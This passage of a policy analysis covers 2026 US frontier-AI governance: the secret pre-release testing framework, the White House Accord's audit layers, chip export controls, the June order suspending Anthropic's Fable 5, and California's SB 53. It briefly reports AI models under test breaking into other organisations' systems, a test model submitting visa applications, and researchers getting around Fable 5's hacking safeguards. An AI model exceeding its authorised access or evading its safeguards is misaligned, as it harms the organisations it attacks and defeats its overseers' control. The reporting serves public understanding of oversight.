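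3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include power companies or banks that could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get access to it.

The order does not authorise a mandatory licence or any requirement for government clearance before release.

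Under the order, the 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, although news reports often describe them as ending with public release. If the partners then have the model to themselves for two weeks, government testing could begin 44 days before the public gets access. The delay also depends on what the developer would have been doing anyway. If a company needs 20 days to prepare a finished model for release to its partners, and the government tests it during that time, a 30-day review adds 10 days. The 90-day review in the draft would have added 70, and that 60-day difference is large when the lead over China is only a few months.

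Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to prepare a model to score well or badly on it. This is an advantage, since the gap between open and closed models looks larger on private tests than on public ones. But secrecy also prevents anyone outside the process from checking whether the threshold is sensible. The order sets that threshold by hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fall below it.

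The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers could decline to take part and that 30 days could be too short to find a model's risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about several companies' models in federal computer systems could attract spies.

### The August framework

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details with developers. The White House said officials had met the 1 August deadline, and on 4 August it briefed companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that companies without an invitation did not know what was in it.

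Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who were briefed on the meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access.

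The limit on employee access could matter more than the 30 days. Keeping staff away from a model for a month could slow both sales and work on its successor. It would also address a real danger, because a company can use a model internally long before releasing it. Nolan notes that an unreleased model was partly responsible for OpenAI's agents hacking other companies in 2026. The rule's effect would depend on how strictly companies have to limit access, which is unclear from the accounts.

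The framework leaves out open models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials. The government can download and test open models without an agreement, but only after release, when nobody can recall them. The exclusion spares American developers of open models the review, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups urged Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished the next day. There was no sign of a public version by early December.

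### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September is a public, one-page document. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not a party.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for attempts to enter computer systems without permission. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

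These layers apply throughout a model's development and use, so they could catch faults that a single test before release would miss. But they mainly test the company's procedures. They don't set a level of danger at which the company must withhold a model, or require it to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government.

Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the companies choose their own auditors and that the Accord sets no common method of testing. Public companies in the United States also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors follow common standards, and a regulator that Congress created in 2002 inspects their firms. Auditors under the Accord have no such regulator, but they do have a reason to please the companies, which decide whether to hire them again.

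Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy, and its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum calling the company a risk. A State Department spokesman quoted in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) said the force's first "action" followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications.

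CAISI changed its name again to match Trump's preferred term, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. With two other agencies, it published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break the rules during training or testing. The practices include notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before letting it resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

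The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. In a statement that evening, the White House said the companies had agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are also to announce by that date how they will put their technical controls in place. They committed to having "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

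The companies only have to hire the auditors by the end of December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor who starts on time may also have to wait a month for the minimum standards, which each company keeps internally. Still, the dates make the Accord easier to enforce through public pressure, because a journalist can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor and who it is.

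### What became of the 2023 commitments

Biden made a similar agreement in July 2023 with seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangers before release, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of the promises called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The number of companies later grew to 16.

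In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had made these commitments, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments. A low score does not prove that a company broke them, because it may have protected its weights well without describing how.

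Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that, in 2026, models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, concludes that the layers of protection companies had built since 2023 clearly failed. A company can keep every promise and still have an accident, so these failures are better evidence of whether the promises were strong enough than of whether companies kept them. In Meta's case, the cause was a mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company, which shows that hiring an outsider does not guarantee a safe test.

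Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger that the drafters knew voluntary pledges would not be enough, which is why Biden followed them with the executive order that Trump later revoked. Buchanan thinks the government needs to act again, though he has consulted for Anthropic.

The Accord improves on the earlier promises by making a board committee responsible and, since December, by setting dates. Sanger also reports that companies agreed to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm during development, which would be a large change. The Accord's wording is weaker, requiring only that companies "partner with" an outside auditor or evaluator.

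### The case for agreements

An agreement can take effect much sooner than a law. Trump's officials produced the August framework in two months, and CAISI could test new models under agreements it already had. The government can also change what it tests as models improve. If Congress wrote a particular hacking test into law, it might be outdated within months, and Congress would have to vote again to replace it.

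Developers may also give testers better information when the two sides trust each other. A company that expects a fine might hand over only what the law requires. A developer that voluntarily shares a version of its model without safeguards, or explains how it trained the model, gives testers more than they could learn from the public version. In return, the government can share threat intelligence that it would not put in a public rulebook.

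The free-market Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) makes a strong case for the Accord. Outside auditors can find a flawed procedure before anyone gets hurt, and companies avoid the delays of a licensing system. If something goes wrong, the auditors' reports can help a court decide whether the company was reckless or unlucky. The promises may also have legal force, because federal law forbids companies to deceive their customers. The FTC could take action against a company that publicly promised an audit and never had one.

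The FTC would find some promises easier to enforce than others. It could prove that a company had no auditor on 31 December much more easily than it could prove that the company's controls were not "robust", a word the Accord does not define. A company that promised only to "aim" for a board meeting could miss the date without having deceived anyone.

### Weak duties and private rules

Voluntary agreements cover only the companies that sign them, and in a race, the companies most tempted to skip safety checks may be the least likely to volunteer for them. A developer that refuses an early test breaks no law, and Cato asks what would happen if a new frontier company chose not to sign the Accord. Courts might treat the Accord's terms as the standard of care for the whole industry, but that could take years.

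The secrecy of the August framework also gives an advantage to the companies that have read it, because they know what officials expect and can plan a release around the review. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out before the meeting that a company that missed the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Early access could also be valuable to trusted partners, since a security firm that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can improve its products first. The public does not know how officials choose these partners.

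The administration could publish the general rules without revealing the classified test. Companies need to know who can apply, how long a review takes, how officials protect company secrets and how to challenge a decision. Publishing that information would not help a hacker. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the testing so that the public can see and question it.

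Critics on the left and right say the early-access scheme is in effect a licence. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says Trump has taken control of model releases without authority from Congress. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Nolan that the scheme was becoming a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". This criticism is compatible with the complaint that companies can ignore the scheme, because the agreements place few firm duties on companies and few limits on officials. Cato observes that the Accord does not say which agency judges a company's controls, what penalties it can impose, or whether a good audit protects the company from legal action.

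### How free companies are to refuse

Most of the companies that agreed to testing or signed the Accord also sell to the government. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on its national security directive. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* lists seven of the eight. Four of those seven (Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) later signed the Accord. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI also have agreements with CAISI.

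That overlap does not prove that developers took part under pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing in 2024, before they won Pentagon contracts in July 2025. In June 2026, OpenAI asked the government to strengthen CAISI, and Anthropic signed the Accord after the Pentagon had excluded it as a supplier. Developers have their own reasons to take part. Government experts may find a dangerous fault before customers do, and a company can tell customers that outsiders have examined its model.

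A company now has more to lose by refusing a test. Trump's June memorandum directs national security agencies to drop suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies. It does not state that refusing a test would count, but a company with large federal contracts might not want to take the risk. A developer with few government customers can refuse more easily, though it may also be less likely to be invited. Companies could judge the risk better if the administration promised in writing that refusing a voluntary test would not affect their contracts.

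Officials have also tried to control releases without a formal agreement. Anthropic had given Mythos to 50 organisations to help them find and fix security flaws, and in the spring it planned to add 70 more. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the White House opposed the plan, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to also serve the government. The company did not say whether it would challenge the government's authority to object. In June, officials used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models.

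## Export controls on chips, encryption and AI models

An export control requires a licence before a product, software or know-how goes to a foreign country or person. Opponents attack most constraints on AI companies for slowing the United States in its race with China, but export controls are meant to slow China. They still reduce American companies' sales, and the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models temporarily deprived the company of its newest product. Congress wrote the law behind that shutdown mainly with goods such as machine tools, sensors and computer chips in mind.

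### How an export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of products with both civilian and military uses. An exporter first checks whether its product is on the control list, then considers the destination, recipient and intended use. A chip might need a licence for China but not for France. An unlisted product may still need a licence if the exporter knows the buyer will use it for a prohibited purpose. BIS and other departments can approve an application, refuse it or attach conditions.

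BIS normally changes these requirements by publishing a rule, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. It has used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letters are private and often precede a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

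An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to China. The rule on these "deemed exports" applies to any foreign person who is not a lawful permanent resident. It covers technology and source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. A deemed export occurs only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that in 2016 BIS said potential access alone did not count as a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works.

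### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, and American intelligence agencies wanted to be able to break the codes foreigners used. The State Department therefore listed encryption software as a munition, alongside missiles and tanks. By the 1990s, ordinary companies needed encryption to protect business records and take payments online.

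From 1992, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version at home and a 40-bit version abroad.

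In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed for telephones. It encrypted calls strongly, but two government agencies each kept half of every chip's key. Police with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and listen. Companies did not have to use the chip, so the government tried to create a market by buying Clipper telephones and making them easier to export.

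Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that the US government could tap, and critics warned that the store of keys would attract thieves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a more basic fault. Each chip sent a block of data identifying the key police should request, but only a 16-bit code protected the block from forgery. A user could forge it by trying about 65,000 values, which blocked police access but kept the strong encryption. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and the administration had abandoned the chip by 1996.

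Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program for strong encryption called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad without the government's permission. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The State Department let anyone export a textbook containing encryption code but required a licence to export the same code on a disk. PGP's supporters therefore printed its source code as a book, which volunteers in Europe scanned to rebuild the program.

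Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the export licensing scheme violated the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court could decide. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but did not decide whether the controls were lawful.

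By then the controls had lost much of their purpose. President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996, and companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for police to recover keys. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. In January 2000, Commerce let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review.

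The controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption by some years. The intelligence agencies' gains from the delay are secret, but some of the harm became clear in 2015, when researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s. Attackers could make a browser and a website use them.

An open-weight AI model resembles the encryption program PGP, because anyone can copy it and the copies can't be recalled. A closed model is much easier to control, since its developer can switch it off. Chips are also easier to control than encryption software was, because a few companies make the most advanced ones in expensive factories and a smuggler has to move each one physically.

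### Chip controls since 2022

The United States has both tightened and loosened its chip controls since October 2022.

| Date | Change | Chinese companies' access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most powerful AI chips and for chip-making equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing for chips and some model weights | No change, because officials never enforced it |
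| April 2025 | Licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China | Tighter |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the more powerful H200, in return for 25% | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale remote access | Tighter |

The revenue-sharing deals are hard to explain on security grounds alone, because a chip is just as useful to the Chinese army if the US government takes a quarter of the price. The deals also gave the government a financial reason to approve sales. The administration's better argument was that selling older chips while withholding the newest would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

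Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. In 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether the rule covered renting out computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

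A US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* equates to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A developer training a frontier model may use 100,000 or more.

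According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS tried to prevent evasion by counting data centres that share work over a network as one, so a customer can't stay under the limit by dividing its rental among them. The requirement also applies if an operator imports chips for a permitted use and later rents them to a Chinese developer. Sending the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the recipient is an American-owned company that meets the conditions. Data centres used only to recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users can be exempt.

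Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will judge each request separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule's effect therefore depends on how many licences officials grant.

The legal basis for restricting remote access to advanced AI chips is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its control, because the provider sends the customer no product, software or technology. It now says that some rentals of computing power have been illegal since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not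 become law by mid-November. BIS can answer that it is regulating what happens to exported chips, which has a firmer legal basis than regulating cloud services directly.

Two other bills introduced in 2025 would extend controls on chips. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. Any bill this Congress does not pass will lapse in January 2027.

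### The effect on Chinese developers

People familiar with Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, told Reuters that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power under the new rule. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about the middle of 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* adds that Moonshot mostly rents computing power from overseas providers and could not make up the shortfall in China.

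Longer gaps between releases would lengthen the average American lead even if each new Chinese model were no further behind at release than before. Suppose a developer's model is three months behind the best American one at release, and the American frontier then advances steadily. The developer is six months behind on average if it releases a model every six months, and nine months behind if it releases one every year. Another Chinese company could release a model in the meantime, however, so China as a whole might lose less than three months.

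Moonshot's expectation is only a forecast by unnamed people, and it assumes a complete cut-off. But the company could receive licences, and it has been looking for computing power in Europe and considering Chinese chips. The evidence of delay is firmer at Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, which missed its planned November release of the GLM-5.5 model. One source blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation. The new rule had barely taken effect, so it cannot explain the missed date, but the source said the rule could push the release into 2027.

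Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly hurts the later training that improves an existing model, while losing computing power hurts the large training runs needed for a new flagship model. Better design can make up for some of the lost computing power. Z.AI says its GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models about three or four times the size.

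Earlier controls did not stop China from catching up. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 limits. But China might have caught up faster without the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Smuggling and foreign subsidiaries make the controls harder to assess. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of buying servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and using such chips in Thailand, probably for training. Neither company responded to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). If he is right, some restricted chips were getting past the controls, but Moonshot also thought American chips were worth considerable trouble to obtain.

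### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

Nvidia has been the most prominent opponent of the controls. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called the controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and the controls had given Chinese competitors the motivation and state support to replace Nvidia. Losing customers also leaves a company less money for research, so controls meant to extend the American lead could eventually shorten it.

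The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues more broadly against the controls. It puts the cost to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and notes that China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals that American manufacturers need. It also argues that the controls make agreement on AI safety harder and could tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan, where American companies have their most advanced chips made.

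The argument about lost revenue is weaker while chips are scarce. Nvidia's total revenue rose by more than half in the year it lost the H20 sales, and a chip it can't sell in China may go to an American developer instead. The loss would matter more if demand elsewhere fell.

A more serious concern is that the controls may lead China to develop substitutes faster. But Beijing already saw its lack of high-end chips as a weakness five years before the controls, and when Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Beijing discouraged companies from buying them. Selling China more chips might therefore not keep it dependent for long. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Chinese chipmakers still struggle to supply enough computing power for training AI models. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

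The case for control is strongest over the next few years, because Chinese developers already have much less computing power than American ones and can't quickly replace what they lose. Each year gives Huawei more time to improve its chips, so the controls are better at delaying Chinese developers than at keeping them behind permanently. Nvidia, which wants to sell to Chinese developers, and Anthropic, which competes with them, have a commercial interest in the outcome.

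### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected cybersecurity partners could use Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

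Officials then held a day of tense calls with Dario Amodei. The government says it asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks said the company had prioritized keeping its product on sale over safety.

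At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This applied to foreigners in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

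In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company considered the finding minor and said other public models could do the same thing. It warned that withdrawing every model with a flaw of this kind would stop almost all new releases. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it took a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems.

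Sacks considered the flaw far more dangerous. The government has not published its evidence, and Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem. But the company later named the models that it said could match the reported result, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. If Anthropic is right, the order could not have kept the ability from China.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with officials and trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to help with testing and computing power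 for joint research. The constraint thus ended in a closer partnership, which Anthropic agreed to while its main product was off the market.

Some observers suspected retaliation because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government also reportedly had no plans to impose export controls on comparable models. Yet within two weeks it asked OpenAI to restrict a new model, which suggests concern about hacking was at least part of the reason for the order.

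### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce's legal position depends on what it considers the export. The possibilities below draw on *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) and the Harvard Law Review essay.

| What Commerce might treat as the export | Who would lose access | Legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Fairly small, because the weights are the technology itself |
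| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive them | Commerce would have to identify the answers and the controlled products they help someone build or use |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules |

The June letter covered any use of the models, which is the hardest position to defend. A user receives answers but never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce could argue that remote use amounts to a release, because a rival can distil a model from enough of its answers. But the deemed export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to something like source code.

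Harvard Law Review also finds a mismatch between the order and the rules Commerce cited. One rule covers military intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to all foreign nationals, including British and Canadian ones. Commerce also cited its power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, which fits better but still requires an export. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was plausible on its face but also doubted that remote use was an export.

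Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have put some model weights on the control list, giving Commerce a clearer basis for controlling them. Trump's officials abandoned the rule in May 2025 and formally removed the category for model weights in November 2026, five months after the order. Any future control on a model is therefore more likely to come by private letter also.

No court has ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose staff in Canada had lost access to the models, sued on 23 June to have a federal judge in Washington cancel the order, but dropped the case once access returned. One of its lawyers said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic never sued. HSF Kramer concludes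 that cooperating may work better than suing for companies in Anthropic's position. That is probably true for a company losing sales every day, but it means judges may rarely review such orders.

### Did Commerce approve OpenAI's customers?

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers instead of the public. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number at around 20 companies and said "the government" had approved them. Some readers took this to mean the Commerce Department was choosing who could use the model.

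OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company limited the release at the government's request and shared the participants' names with officials. Fortune adds that the government gave feedback on those names. Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman beforehand, and CAISI, which is part of Commerce, tested it. But none of these accounts says that Commerce approved individual customers.

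OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the model to the public two days later. Axios reported that the administration had given it a "green light", but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. That may be legally correct, since nobody is known to have sent OpenAI an order. But OpenAI made its decision two weeks after Commerce forced its main competitor to withdraw a product, and it said openly that it did not want such a process to become normal.

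### What an emergency order gains and loses

An emergency order takes effect within hours, while a normal rule can take months. If a model can help people break into hospitals or power companies, the damage may be done before officials finish a review. In June, officials had to act before they could be sure how serious the flaw was. A company can recover from losing a product for a few weeks, but the damage from a successful attack may be irreversible. If officials honestly believed that Anthropic was refusing to fix a serious danger, they had a reasonable case for a temporary halt.

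They could have acted just as quickly and still given more information. Lutnick could have described the danger in a classified letter to people at Anthropic with security clearances, and told the public in general terms what the company had to do to get the order lifted. Other developers would then have known whether their own models had the same problem. The November chip rule also took effect before the public could comment, but BIS published the full text and its reasons, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

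The order also fit the danger poorly. An American criminal could use the same technique as a foreign one, and most foreign users had nothing to do with hacking. Commerce restricted access by nationality because export law gives it power over foreigners, not because nationality predicts misuse. Barring Anthropic's foreign staff may have kept away some of the people best able to fix the flaw. Officials could have asked Anthropic to block hacking-related uses, or let organisations that could vouch for their users keep access, as they did for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

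A company that thinks an order is mistaken has few ways to challenge it quickly. The 2018 export control law exempts most decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, though a company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that even a sound technical finding needs a structured process, and wants a new agency to provide one. More simply, Congress could make such orders expire after a week unless officials gave a judge written reasons. Under that rule, the government could still have stopped access to Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, but it would have had to give a judge its reasons by 19 June.

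The shutdown also affected the race for foreign customers. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded to the order by warning that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order was not aimed at Europe and may have reflected a real security concern. A European hospital choosing a supplier has to plan for a possible interruption whatever the motive behind it.

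## Binding laws in the United States, the European Union and China

Commerce had to stretch export law to cover Fable 5 because Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and it still had not done so by early December 2026. Several American states, the European Union and China have binding rules for AI developers, which differ mainly in how early officials can step in.

### What a law can require

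The lightest rules make a developer publish information. The heaviest make it wait for permission before it trains a model.

| Requirement | What the developer must do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish a safety plan or facts about each model | California and the EU, with New York and Illinois following in January 2027 |
| Incident reports | Tell officials about serious accidents by a deadline | The same places |
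| Outside audit | Let an independent party check its safety work | Illinois, from January 2028 |
| Approval before release | Wait for officials to assess the product | China, for chatbots and similar public services |
| Approval before training | Wait for officials to assess the plan | None of the three |

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield describes how light rules could become stricter over time. At first, a company would only have to notify the government of a large training run. Later, it would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually, a regulator could refuse permission, as regulators already can for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

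Belfield would also tighten security and inspect data centres. The research organisation RAND grades protection against theft from level 1 to level 5. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, and in 2024 Belfield judged that no AI company had reached it. To find secret training runs, an auditor could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that a chip is busy with undeclared work, but it does not show what the chip is computing.

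In Belfield's last phase, regulators would use independent tests to decide whether a company could release a model. They could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before release. A company that ignored the rules would lose access to advanced chips, which would give regulators more leverage than a fine.

Belfield expects the burden to be small because only a few companies carry out frontier training runs, once or twice a year each, and they already assess risks when they plan. This argument is more persuasive about paperwork than about the time spent waiting for a decision. Suppose a training cluster costs $10 billion and lasts five years. It loses about $5.5 million in value a day, so a 30-day wait with the chips idle would cost about $164 million. The company could give the chips other work or apply early, though applying early might mean finalizing its plans before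 the latest research results came in.

Approval before training also relies on predictions, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Its advantage over a check before release is that it comes before anyone can steal the weights or use the model inside the company.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers in this group with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without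 human supervision, or escapes control.

The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a model. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. SB 53 protects safety staff who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

A company can violate SB 53 by breaking its own safety plan. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little, because a vague plan is harder to break. The state cannot stop a release or reject a plan for being too weak.

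SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Before passing the bill, legislators lowered a maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. As a result, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. SB 53 would not require a developer to report that a foreign government had quietly copied the best American model, even if this erased the national lead.

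SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a Pentagon contract that the public has never seen could override a state safety duty.

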